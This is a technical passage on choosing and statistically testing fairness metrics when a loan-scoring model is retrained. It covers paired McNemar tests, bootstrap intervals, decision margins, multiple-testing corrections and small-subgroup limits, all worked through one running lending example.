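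*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) turns this into a limit that an evaluator can calculate. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR can't be less than the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. For both models in the example, this minimum is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The frozen model's total was 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48, and the updated model's was 0.105 + 0.05 = 0.155. The update could improve both kinds of fairness at once because the frozen model's total was far above the minimum.

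The theorem in the paper's title is broader. If two groups differ in any way, a model that passes every metric on a finite list will still fail some other metric, even if the groups have equal base rates. The proof uses the fact that many group metrics compare averages between groups, and two different populations always differ in the average of some quantity. That quantity may be trivial, so the theorem doesn't prove that every model treats people badly. It does mean that a lender can't prove a model fair by adding more metrics. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people affected.

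All these results assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can be achieved together if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. That could matter to a lender over several years, but it doesn't help with scoring two models on the same past applicants.

### How much a tolerance helps

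Few evaluators need gaps of exactly zero. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched a grid of base rates, error rates and precision for combinations that keep the gaps in FPR, false-negative rate and precision within a given tolerance. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, they found 199,314. With five points, they still found many, even when base rates differed by nearly 20 points.

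Better predictions can resolve a conflict between metrics that a tolerance alone can't. Suppose the lender allows gaps of five points. The updated model has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 35% for group A. Even if B's rates were as favourable as the tolerance allows, at 80% and 30%, B's precision would be 73%, more than ten points below A's. But a model with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% for A, and 75% and 5% for B, would have a precision of about 94% in both groups.

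Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people whose selection would keep all three gaps small without lowering precision. In a Taiwanese loan dataset, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found such a set no matter what share of people they selected. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% and 45%, they found one only when selecting 5–10% of people. But a small difference in base rates didn't guarantee success. For one Ukrainian school exam, the rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and no set worked.

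Because the search used the true outcomes, it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information on an application form.

### Metrics that repeat one another

Some metrics always agree because they are the same number in another form. For example, every repayer is either approved or refused, so the gap in true-positive rates equals the gap in false-negative rates, and reporting both adds no information.

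Other metrics have different formulas but tend to move together. Majumder and colleagues tested 30 metrics for this kind of redundancy on seven datasets of 297 to 48,842 records. They trained a logistic regression model and two versions designed to reduce bias, using 25 different splits of each dataset. They then clustered the metrics that were most strongly correlated. The 26 metrics that assess a model's predictions formed seven clusters, and the four that assess a dataset formed three. The gaps in selection rate and TPR were in one cluster, and the gap in false discovery rate, which is the same size as the gap in precision, was in another.

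Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one metric from each relevant cluster. This reduces the number of metrics to test, but their method has three weaknesses.

The clusters group metrics by how strongly they correlate, whether positively or negatively. This makes sense for metrics that are equal in size and opposite in sign, such as the signed gaps in true-positive and false-negative rates. However, two metrics can also share a cluster because one kind of unfairness reliably grows as the other shrinks. An evaluator who keeps only one of them will miss the conflict.

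They also suggest that evaluators can ignore two clusters because their scores barely varied across the 25 splits. These clusters contain the Theil index and related measures of individual and between-group inequality. But a small range may only reflect the metric's scale. In the COMPAS data, one of these "insensitive" metrics, the between-group coefficient of variation, fell about 40% after a bias correction, from 0.088 to 0.052. Low variation between random splits can also make a real change easier to detect. This evidence therefore doesn't justify dropping these metrics from an evaluation of individual fairness.

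The third weakness is that the study used the same cut-off for every metric with an ideal value of zero, counting any score within 0.1 of zero as fair. The coefficient of variation is twice the square root of the generalised entropy index, another metric in the study, so the two always rank models in the same order. Yet they led to opposite verdicts in five of the seven datasets. For the German credit data, the index was 0.076, which counts as fair, and the coefficient was 0.55, which doesn't. Between 23% and 77% of the 26 metrics led to an "unfair" verdict, depending on the dataset, but some of the disagreement between metrics comes from the cut-off.

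Across the seven datasets, reweighting the training cases, a correction designed to reduce bias, moved 106 of the 182 scores towards their ideal value, moved 59 (about a third) away from it, and left 17 unchanged. The paper defines the columns for these counts in two opposite ways, and the figures here follow the definition that fits its conclusion.

### Why correlated metrics can separate after retraining

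Estimating how fairness metrics correlate requires many models, because each model has only one score per metric. Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, generate many classifiers from the same data, discard the inaccurate ones and calculate how the metrics correlate across the rest. They then pick a few metrics to represent the others for that training data and type of model. Retraining on feedback changes the training data, so the correlations may no longer hold.

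The loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose the decisions for group A stay as they were under the frozen model, and an update raises the number of repayers approved in B from 120 to 140. It could do this by being more lenient towards B, or by getting better at telling B's repayers from its defaulters:

| | Frozen | More lenient towards B | Better predictions for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's repayers approved | 120 | 140 | 140 |
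| B's defaulters approved | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| DPR | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| EOD | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AOD | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| PPD | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who saw only lenient updates would conclude that DPR, EOD and AOD improve together while PPD gets worse. An update that improves predictions instead improves EOD by the same amount, leaves DPR and AOD unchanged, and improves PPD slightly. If the evaluator used DPR to represent EOD and AOD, they would miss this improvement in EOD.

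Studies of bias correction support this caution. Chen and colleagues found that changes in selection-rate gap, EOD and AOD were positively correlated across 256 combinations of method and task. However, larger improvements in these metrics went with larger increases in the unprivileged group's selection rate, TPR and FPR, as in the lenient update. Feedback from applicants might change a model in other ways. *FairFLRep* (2025) repaired neural networks to improve one metric at a time and found that the other metrics often changed too, sometimes for the worse. The pattern differed between images and tabular data, and the losses were more severe in the more complex of two networks.

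Improving one fairness metric doesn't have to worsen the others. *IFFair* (2025) reweighted training cases and reports that no metric got worse in 28 comparisons, which covered four metrics on each of seven datasets. Metrics it didn't test could still have worsened.

### Can one number measure disagreement?

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index. For each pair of metrics, the index averages how far apart the groups' scores are after rescaling to 0 to 1 and how differently the metrics rank the groups. It then averages the results over all pairs. Zero means perfect agreement, and Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement. For a face recognition model, the index ranged from about 1.00 to 1.14, depending on the decision threshold.

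The paper gives these results for four groups at one threshold:

| Group | Accuracy | FPR | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

By all three metrics, the model works best for group A and worst for group D. However, a higher number is better for accuracy and worse for the two error rates, and the published formula has no step to reverse either scale. Ranking the raw numbers therefore puts A first for accuracy and last for both error rates, which gives an average rank difference of 1.33 and a full index of about 0.91. Reversing accuracy first reduces the rank difference to zero and the index to about 0.02. Much of the disagreement that Alsayed reports could therefore come from the direction of the scales.

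Alsayed also grouped people by the first letter of their names, with A to F in one group and S to Z in another, rather than by any demographic trait. These groups are enough to try out a formula, but they can't show how often metrics conflict when measuring real disadvantage.

Even a corrected index would help little in judging an update, because it wouldn't show which metrics conflict, and adding several near-copies of one metric would lower it. Sheng and colleagues use the PQ Index to summarise one rate across all the groups, but it gives separate scores for selection rates and error rates, so someone still has to choose between them. A table showing the direction and size of each metric's change is more useful than either index.

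### Choosing primary and secondary metrics

Counting how many metrics improved gives a result that depends on which metrics are in the set. Of the five group metrics that Taka and colleagues used, two concern selection rates, two concern error rates and only one concerns precision. EOD is also one of the two differences averaged in AOD. An update that equalises error rates at the expense of precision can therefore easily improve more metrics than it worsens.

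A better approach is to start with the harms that the model could cause and find a metric for each:

| Possible harm | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses creditworthy people more often in one group | EOD | Takes recorded repayment as the right answer |
| One group gets fewer loans, perhaps because of past discrimination | DPR | Ignores differences in ability to repay |
| Approved borrowers default more often in one group | PPD | Can improve when the lender refuses more good applicants |
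| Nearly identical applicants get opposite decisions | Consistency | Depends on the definition of similarity |
| Changing the recorded gender changes the decision | Counterfactual flip rate | Misses discrimination through other features |

The evaluator then names one or two of these as the primary metrics for judging whether the update is an improvement. The choice depends on the setting. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a reasonable aim in hiring or admissions but hard to justify when predicting reoffending. Grazioso and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where doctors have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis if a disease is really more common in one gender.

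If most complaints to the lender are about wrongful refusals, EOD is a natural primary metric. PPD is a good second one, because it is likely to get worse as error rates become more equal. The lender should decide in advance how large an increase in PPD it will accept. In the running example, EOD fell by 15 percentage points and PPD rose by nine. If the lender allowed PPD to rise by at most five points, the update would fail, even though most metrics improved.

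All other metrics are secondary. The evaluator reports them whatever they show, and they can prompt further investigation, but they don't decide the verdict. Treating them as secondary also means that fewer results need correction for multiple testing. If a secondary metric reveals a serious, unforeseen harm, the lender should still stop the update and disclose that it is departing from the plan.

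Whoever chooses the metrics should write down their reasons before anyone scores the updated model. The note might say that EOD is primary because creditworthy applicants who are refused have few other ways to borrow. It should also explain why DPR is not primary, since people worried about past discrimination may object to that choice.

### What the law requires

Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended it, specifies how to measure bias. From 2 December 2027, the Act will require data for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III to be examined for possible biases, but the law leaves most of the choice of metric to providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, the interpretation of discrimination law.

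EU discrimination law doesn't set a numerical limit on gaps in approval rates. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. A gap in approval rates doesn't prove this, but it can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the lender. Indirect discrimination can also occur when approval rates are equal.

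The US has a more specific test, the four-fifths rule from employment law. As Narla explains, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, the lender in the example clearly fails before the update, with a ratio of 0.59, and passes after it, with a ratio of 0.83. With nine fewer approvals in group B after the update, it would have failed again. The rule covers only selection rates, so it does not apply to the wider gap in precision, and it is no basis for using 0.8 as a cut-off for ratios of error rates.

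### Who should choose

Technical experts know which metrics conflict and which are redundant, but they have no special authority to decide whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a loan someone can't repay. People who know the field may not think of every relevant metric, but Anahideh and colleagues suggest that they can at least rule out the irrelevant ones.

The people affected can judge the harms, but asking them to choose a formula is difficult. Cheng and colleagues (2021) tried this approach with parents and social workers, and Taka and colleagues note that it depends on explaining the metrics and their subtle differences well.

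Metric elicitation avoids the formulas by inferring the weights from people's choices between outcomes. For example, a participant who wants to keep EOD and PPD low might compare the results of both loan models. If EOD has a weight of w and PPD has a weight of 1 − w, the frozen model scores 0.20w + 0.074(1 − w) and the updated model scores 0.05w + 0.167(1 − w), where lower is better. If the participant prefers the updated model, w must be above about 0.38. Comparing more pairs of models would narrow the range of possible values for w.

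The calculation assumes that people care only about these two gaps and trade them off at a constant rate. A participant who objects to refusing more of group A's repayers can't express that objection through w.

A sensible approach is for experts to work out which combinations of results are possible, for applicants and loan officers to say which harms matter most, and for a named person at the lender to make the final choice within the law. Applicants and loan officers don't have to agree on exact weights, since someone who sets w at 0.5 and someone who sets it at 0.9 would both prefer the updated model. The lender has to settle a disagreement over which model to use only if some people set w below 0.38.

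## Testing whether a fairness gap changed

The equal opportunity difference (EOD) and predictive parity difference (PPD) of the two loan models are estimates from 1,000 applicants, and another 1,000 would have given different values. Weighing one metric against the other ignores this uncertainty. In the running example, EOD fell from 20 percentage points to 5, and the evaluator needs to know how much of that fall could be due to which applicants happened to be in the test set.

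### Scoring the same people twice

The frozen and updated models scored the same applicants, which makes this a paired comparison. Each applicant has two decisions, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | A's repayers | B's repayers | A's defaulters | B's defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 300 | 110 | 57 | 34 |
| Gains approval | 15 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Loses approval | 36 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
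| Both models refuse | 69 | 50 | 102 | 124 |
| Total | 420 | 200 | 180 | 200 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) changed by (15 − 36) ÷ 420 = −5 points in group A and by (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = +10 points in group B, so the gap shrank by 15 points. For a group of n people, the variance of the change in its rate is approximately:

[gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n] ÷ n²

This gives 0.00028 for A's repayers and 0.00095 for B's. Adding the two and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Treating the frozen and updated results as two separate samples would instead mean adding p(1 − p)/n for all four TPRs, which gives a standard error of 5.5 points. That method would need about two and a half times as many applicants to match the precision of the paired comparison.

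Pairing helps because the models agree about most people. If the test set contains many easy cases, both models look better, and the effect largely cancels when they are compared. With separate samples, one model could look better just because its sample had more easy cases. An approximate 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −21.9 to −8.1 points with pairing and from −25.9 to −4.1 without it.

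The evaluator has to test the change in the gap directly, rather than test each model's gap separately and compare the results. The frozen model's gap of 20 points has an interval of 12 to 28, which excludes zero, while the updated model's gap of 5 points has an interval of −3 to 13, which includes it. But a gap could also go from significant to not significant by shrinking from 8 points to 7.

McNemar's test is the usual way to test for a change within one group. It uses only the people whose decisions changed. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that treats the two models' results as separate proportions. The test statistic is (gained − lost)² ÷ (gained + lost), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The value is 8.6 for A's repayers and 10 for B's, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either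 change. The same test works for the counterfactual flip rate. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses it to check whether changing a job applicant's details moves them into or out of the shortlist.

All these calculations concern two particular models, so they leave out the variation between training seeds.

### What the changed decisions mean for applicants

Across both groups, 87 people gained approval and 67 lost it, so 154 people, about 15% of the applicants, would get a different decision. Total approvals rose by only 20, from 568 to 588, which is small enough to be chance (McNemar's statistic is 2.6). A lender watching only the approval rate might miss how many decisions changed.

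Of the 67 who lost approval, 46 would have repaid. Ten of those 46 were in group B, which the update helped on average. The additional loans to other members of group B do not make these ten better off. Of the 87 who gained approval, 42 would default.

The share of decisions that changed was also higher in B (20.5%) than in A (12%). *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), which compares models of similar accuracy, gives a reason to expect this. People close to the threshold are the most likely to get a different decision. Optimising for fairness also tends to change more decisions in the smaller group, because each change moves that group's average further. Members of a minority may therefore face less predictable decisions as a side effect of trying to help them.

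A changed decision is easier to defend if it reflects new, relevant information about the applicant. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) considers models that gain a type of data available for only some patients. Retraining also changes the weights on the old features, so it can reverse the order of two patients who both lack the new data, even though nothing new is known about either. Similarly, if a loan model is retrained on feedback, one applicant's complaint can change the decision on someone who never complained.

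The evaluator can check how many of the 46 creditworthy people who lost approval also lose it under the control retrain. If most do, retraining caused the losses rather than the feedback. If few do, the lender should read some of the files to see whether the feedback gives a good reason for the refusals.

### Why small gaps look larger than they are

EOD and several other metrics use absolute gaps, which can't be negative. If groups A and B have exactly the same TPR, A's measured rate may still be three points higher in one test set and B's three points higher in another. The signed gaps average zero, but the absolute gaps average three points, which is above the true value of zero.

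The effect can be large in a test set of 1,000. In the example, the updated model's TPR gap has a standard error of 3.9 points, so if the true gap were zero, the measured gap would average about three points. The effect is much smaller when the true gap is wide, because the estimates then nearly always fall on the same side of zero.

When the evaluator subtracts one absolute gap from another, the two errors cancel only if they are the same size. Ceross and Zhu work through a case in which they don't. The frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the gap really grows by five points. The table shows what audits of different sizes would find on average:

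| People per period, smaller and larger group | Upward error, frozen model | Upward error, updated model | Average estimate of the 5-point increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 3.05 |

The audit overestimates the frozen model's gap more than the updated model's, so it subtracts too much and makes the update look less harmful than it is. The count n includes only people with the relevant true label, such as repayers, so the last row could require well over 2,500 applicants per period.

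Averaging over more periods doesn't remove the error. With ten periods of the largest size, the estimates vary only about a third as much as with one, but they still cluster around 3.05. Having more people in each period would reduce the error.

The problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found that six ways of summarising differences between many groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, all exaggerate those differences. In its simulations with equal-sized groups, dividing the same people into more groups made the error larger. This is another reason to be wary of comparing attributes with different numbers of groups, such as gender and age.

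For one of the summaries, the variance between groups, the error has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 people. The true variance in accuracy across groups is zero, but the measured variance will average 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.0032, as if the groups typically differed from the average by nearly six percentage points. The evaluator can correct this by subtracting the sampling variance.

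### Deciding how large a change matters

With enough data, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. The evaluator therefore also needs a decision margin, the smallest change that counts, and has to fix it before seeing the results. Ceross and Zhu compare the whole interval for the change with the margin, which gives four possible verdicts:

| Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
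| Entirely below minus the margin | Reduction |
| Entirely above plus the margin | Increase |
| Entirely between the two | Change within the margin |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

Here are the results for the running example with a margin of five points. Each gap is A's rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| Rate | Frozen gap | Updated gap | Change | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
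| Selection rate | 28.0 | 10.5 | −17.5 | −22.6 to −12.4 | Reduction |
| TPR | 20.0 | 5.0 | −15.0 | −21.9 to −8.1 | Reduction |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 20.0 | 0.0 | −20.0 | −27.8 to −12.2 | Reduction |
| Precision | 7.4 | 16.7 | +9.3 | +3.9 to +14.8 | Inconclusive |

Without pairing, the verdict on TPR would have been inconclusive too, because that interval reaches −4.1.

The FPR result applies only to the signed gap. The updated model's gap is zero in this test set, so its true gap could favour either group. If B's true rate is now higher, part of the 20-point change created a new gap in the opposite direction. For the change in the absolute gap, the upper end of the interval is about −3 rather than −12, so the result becomes inconclusive.

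Pairing can even make an estimate of the change in an absolute gap less precise. If both models' gaps favour the same group, errors that affect both models tend to cancel. If the gaps favour different groups, taking absolute values reverses the sign of one error, so the errors add up. In simulations by Ceross and Zhu, correlation between the two models' predictions cut the variance of the estimated change by about half when the gaps favoured the same group and raised it by half when they favoured different groups.

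An inconclusive result doesn't show that the gap stayed the same. To conclude that any change is within the margin, the evaluator needs an interval narrower than twice the margin. The TPR interval is 13.8 points wide, so the evaluator couldn't reach that conclusion here with a margin of five points, even if the estimate were zero. Narrowing the interval enough would take nearly twice as many applicants, or about 190 times as many for a margin of half a point.

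#### Who has to prove what

The inconclusive result for precision matters because the lender in the example allows PPD to rise by at most five points. The estimate of 9.3 exceeds that limit, but the interval includes values below it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to handle such uncertainty. The "optimist" assumes a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, and the "pessimist" assumes it is unfair until the data prove that it is good enough for every group. For PPD, the optimist would approve the update and the pessimist would stop it.

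For a lender that already has a working model, the pessimist's rule seems better for a harm the lender has promised to limit, because otherwise the lender could pass almost any update by using a tiny test set. The rule would be too strict for dozens of secondary metrics, because a few results would nearly always be inconclusive.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the size of a single model's gap. Its procedure for certifying a violation limits the chance of certifying one when the gap is within the tolerance. For early warnings, it offers more sensitive tests that allow more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance. An evaluator could use the strict procedure before publicly reporting a violation and a sensitive one to decide which secondary metrics to examine more closely.

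### Choosing how to calculate the interval

The interval of 1.96 standard errors works well for signed gaps in large groups. For absolute gaps and more complicated metrics, evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw applicants from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculate the change. They must keep each applicant's two decisions together to preserve the benefit of pairing. They repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the percentile interval. The basic interval flips the percentile interval around the original estimate, so its width is the same but its position can differ.

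The choice of interval can change the verdict. In Ceross and Zhu's earlier example of a growing gap that appeared to shrink, the percentile interval ran from −3.2 to +1.6, which is inconclusive at a margin of half a point. The basic interval ran from −5.4 to −0.6, which counts as a reduction. When they repeated the calculation with five million draws, the basic interval's upper end was too close to −0.5 to settle the verdict.

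They also measured how often each method goes wrong. They took 20 simulated histories in which a model was retrained on a fixed schedule and audited each one 100 times, using the same models but new people each time. Each audit covered ten periods, with 1,250 people per period. The table shows the results for TPR, with a margin of half a point. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true change, should be 95%.

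| Interval | Coverage | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals gave almost five times as many correct verdicts, but 14 times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the 43 wrong verdicts were false claims that the gap had shrunk. Among audits that reached a verdict, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. The method that gave a clear answer most often was also the least reliable of the three, so how often a method gives a clear answer is a poor basis for choosing one.

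Percentile intervals aren't always better, though. In the example where a five-point increase looks like 3.05, they contained the true change in only 12% of audits, compared with 69% for basic intervals. The percentile method still led to the correct verdict of an increase in 58% of those audits, and never to a wrong one. This is possible because an interval from 2 to 4, for example, misses the true value of 5 but still lies above the margin.

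Ceross and Zhu also tried combining cautious intervals for every rate, which guarantees at least 95% coverage under their sampling assumptions. In one audit with 5,000 people per period and an estimate of 0.05 points, this method gave an interval from −7.6 to +7.7, while the percentile interval ran from −0.6 to +0.9. Intervals as wide as the first rarely allow a conclusion.

Using a larger audit helps more than using a better interval method. With the percentile method, the share of audits that reached a correct verdict on TPR rose from 3.9% with 1,250 people per period to 29.8% with 5,000 and 56.6% with 20,000. These figures come from simulated logistic regression models and may not hold for a tree model for loans. A lender can check by simulating test sets that have a known change in the gap and group sizes and rates similar to its own, then counting how often each method reaches the correct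 verdict.

With many groups, resampling causes another problem, because each bootstrap sample adds noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was equally accurate for 100 groups of equal size. In 1,000 trials, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even after a correction for the original sampling noise. Correcting for both sources of noise raised coverage to 99.7%. On a US census dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and by age, while the corrected ones were compatible with no difference.

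### When the test set represents the wrong people

An interval describes uncertainty about the population that the test set represents. If that isn't the population of interest, a narrow interval can be precisely wrong. Ceross and Zhu demonstrate this with US Census Bureau survey data on employment. They trained models on data from 2013, updated them on a fixed schedule and compared the FPRs of Black and white people in 29 states over ten survey years up to 2024. Some survey records stand for more people than others, so the researchers calculated the change in the gap twice:

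| | Every record counts equally | Records weighted by the people they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the FPR gap | −0.691 points | +0.528 points |
| Change in the FPR for Black people | +0.556 points | +1.063 points |

Both columns used the same models, predictions and records. With a margin of half a point, the estimates would suggest a smaller gap in one column and a larger gap in the other, although the researchers didn't calculate intervals for them. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both, so even the apparent reduction in the gap did not mean fewer false positives for them.

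A lender may run into this problem if its test set contains extra files from a small group or only the cases that were easy to verify. The lender should decide which applicants the result is meant to describe and choose the weights before scoring the models.

### Testing many metrics at once

An evaluator who checks 17 metrics for each of three protected attributes makes 51 comparisons. If nothing has changed and each comparison is tested at the 5% level, about two or three will look significant by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or about 93%.

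The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests. With 51 tests, each p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing changed, must be below 0.00098. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/51, the next with 0.05/50 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

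False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the average share of false findings among all findings, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator looks for the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/51, and accepts that result and all those ranked above it. Suppose the six smallest of the 51 p-values are as follows, and the rest are above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
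|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00100 | 0.00196 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.00102 | 0.00294 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.00104 | 0.00392 |
| 5 | 0.0048 | 0.00106 | 0.00490 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.00109 | 0.00588 |

Holm's method accepts two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five.

#### Bounds that hold for every metric together

Simultaneous bootstrap bounds account for all the comparisons at once and give an interval for each change. For each bootstrap sample, the evaluator calculates the change in every metric, measures how many standard errors each change is from its original estimate, and records the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces 1.96 in all the intervals.

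With 51 independent comparisons, the multiplier would be about 3.29. The interval for the change in the TPR gap would then run from −26.6 to −3.4 points, and the verdict at a five-point margin would be inconclusive. But fairness metrics overlap, so the comparisons are not independent. If they behaved like ten independent ones, the multiplier would be 2.80, the upper end of the interval would be −5.2 points, and the verdict would still be a reduction.

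*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops bounds of this kind for one model and many overlapping groups. The method rescales the differences so that tiny groups don't make the bounds uselessly wide for the other groups. In tests, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 82–84% of the time with 100 records and 88–91% with 1,600, so the method needs a reasonably large test set.

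They control the chance of any false certificate when certifying that groups are treated acceptably, but use false-discovery control when flagging groups for investigation, because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, to find groups whose FPR was at least five percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

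A lender needs simultaneous bounds to claim that no group's gap grew by more than five points, but false-discovery control is enough if it only wants to list changes for its staff to look into.

The bootstrap takes a lot of computing when there are many groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that tests a hypothesized gap by finding the smallest reweighting of the records that would produce exactly that gap. If the weights have to become very unequal, the gap is implausible. The paper reports coverage closer to the intended level than the bootstrap's, in a small fraction of the computing time.

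#### What correlation does to each method

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the metrics are related, but they are too strict when many metrics repeat one another. If all 51 metrics were copies of one number, a single test at 5% would be enough, yet both methods would still start with a threshold of 0.00098.

Standard false-discovery control is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Cherian and Candès prove that their flagging method works in large samples for separate groups, and also for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no and the benchmark is known. The proof for overlapping groups doesn't directly cover a change between two models, which has three possible values because a person can gain approval, lose it or see no change. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely than they prove. A cautious evaluator can use a version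 of false-discovery control that is valid under any dependence, but with 51 tests it makes every threshold about 4.5 times stricter.

Redundant metrics also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds. Suppose EOD has improved with a p-value near zero, and an unrelated metric has a p-value of 0.008. With 51 tests, the unrelated metric ranks second and misses its threshold of 0.002. If the evaluator adds ten near-copies of EOD, it ranks twelfth out of 61, and its threshold rises to 0.0098. The unrelated metric now counts as a finding, although its p-value hasn't changed.

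Simultaneous bounds avoid both problems because resampling whole applicants preserves the correlations between metrics. An extra copy of EOD barely changes the largest distance in each sample. These bounds are therefore the best choice for many related metrics if the test set is large enough.

A summary score can undermine a correction for multiple testing by making the result depend on how many comparisons were run. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* applies Benjamini–Hochberg to up to 90 comparisons, then combines the results in a risk score. The score adds three points for each failure and one for each result that needs investigation, then divides the total by three times the number of comparisons. Nine failures in 30 comparisons give a score of 0.30, which counts as high risk. Adding 60 comparisons that pass lowers the score to 0.10, which counts as low risk.

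#### Limiting the number of tests

The easiest way to lose less statistical power to a correction is to run fewer formal tests. If the lender names EOD and PPD as its primary metrics and will claim success only if both meet their targets, it can test each at the 5% level without correction, because one lucky result isn't enough. If meeting either target is enough, it has to correct for two tests, which reduces power far less than correcting for 51.

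The evaluator also has to count tests of models that the lender may try later. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses Holm's method to correct for testing several models and several undesirable influences on their predictions. If someone plans to try a fairness-aware model when the original fails, the paper advises including that model among the candidates from the start. Otherwise, repeated retraining can produce a pass by chance, even if the lender corrects for all the metrics in each round.

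### When a subgroup is too small to test

Intersectional groups can be much smaller than the 20-person groups in the earlier example. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 possible groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before considering age. A test set of 1,000 applicants would leave most of those groups empty. In a group of one person, a model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

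Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated when a group is too small for a test of selection rates to detect a disadvantage at the 5% level. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten for the test to detect a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% overall, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is refused.

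Their method uses a standard large-sample formula when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and then updates on the data. They compared this method with a fixed rule that flags any gap above ten points. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule flagged a problem in roughly half of 20 random splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. The fixed rule also failed to flag a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group in census data.

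Tests for changes between two models have a similar limit. In an exact version of McNemar's test, the p-value is 0.063 if five decisions change and all five people lose approval, and 0.031 if six do. So a group with fewer than six changed decisions cannot show a significant change at the 0.05 level. With a Bonferroni correction for 51 tests, a group needs at least eleven changed decisions, all in the same direction. If 1,000 applicants are divided into 50 groups of 20, and 15% of decisions change, each group has an average of three changed decisions.

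*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain. This "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 3 to 21 scores 3, and the same gap with an interval from −5 to 29 scores 0. The overall score is the average across groups.

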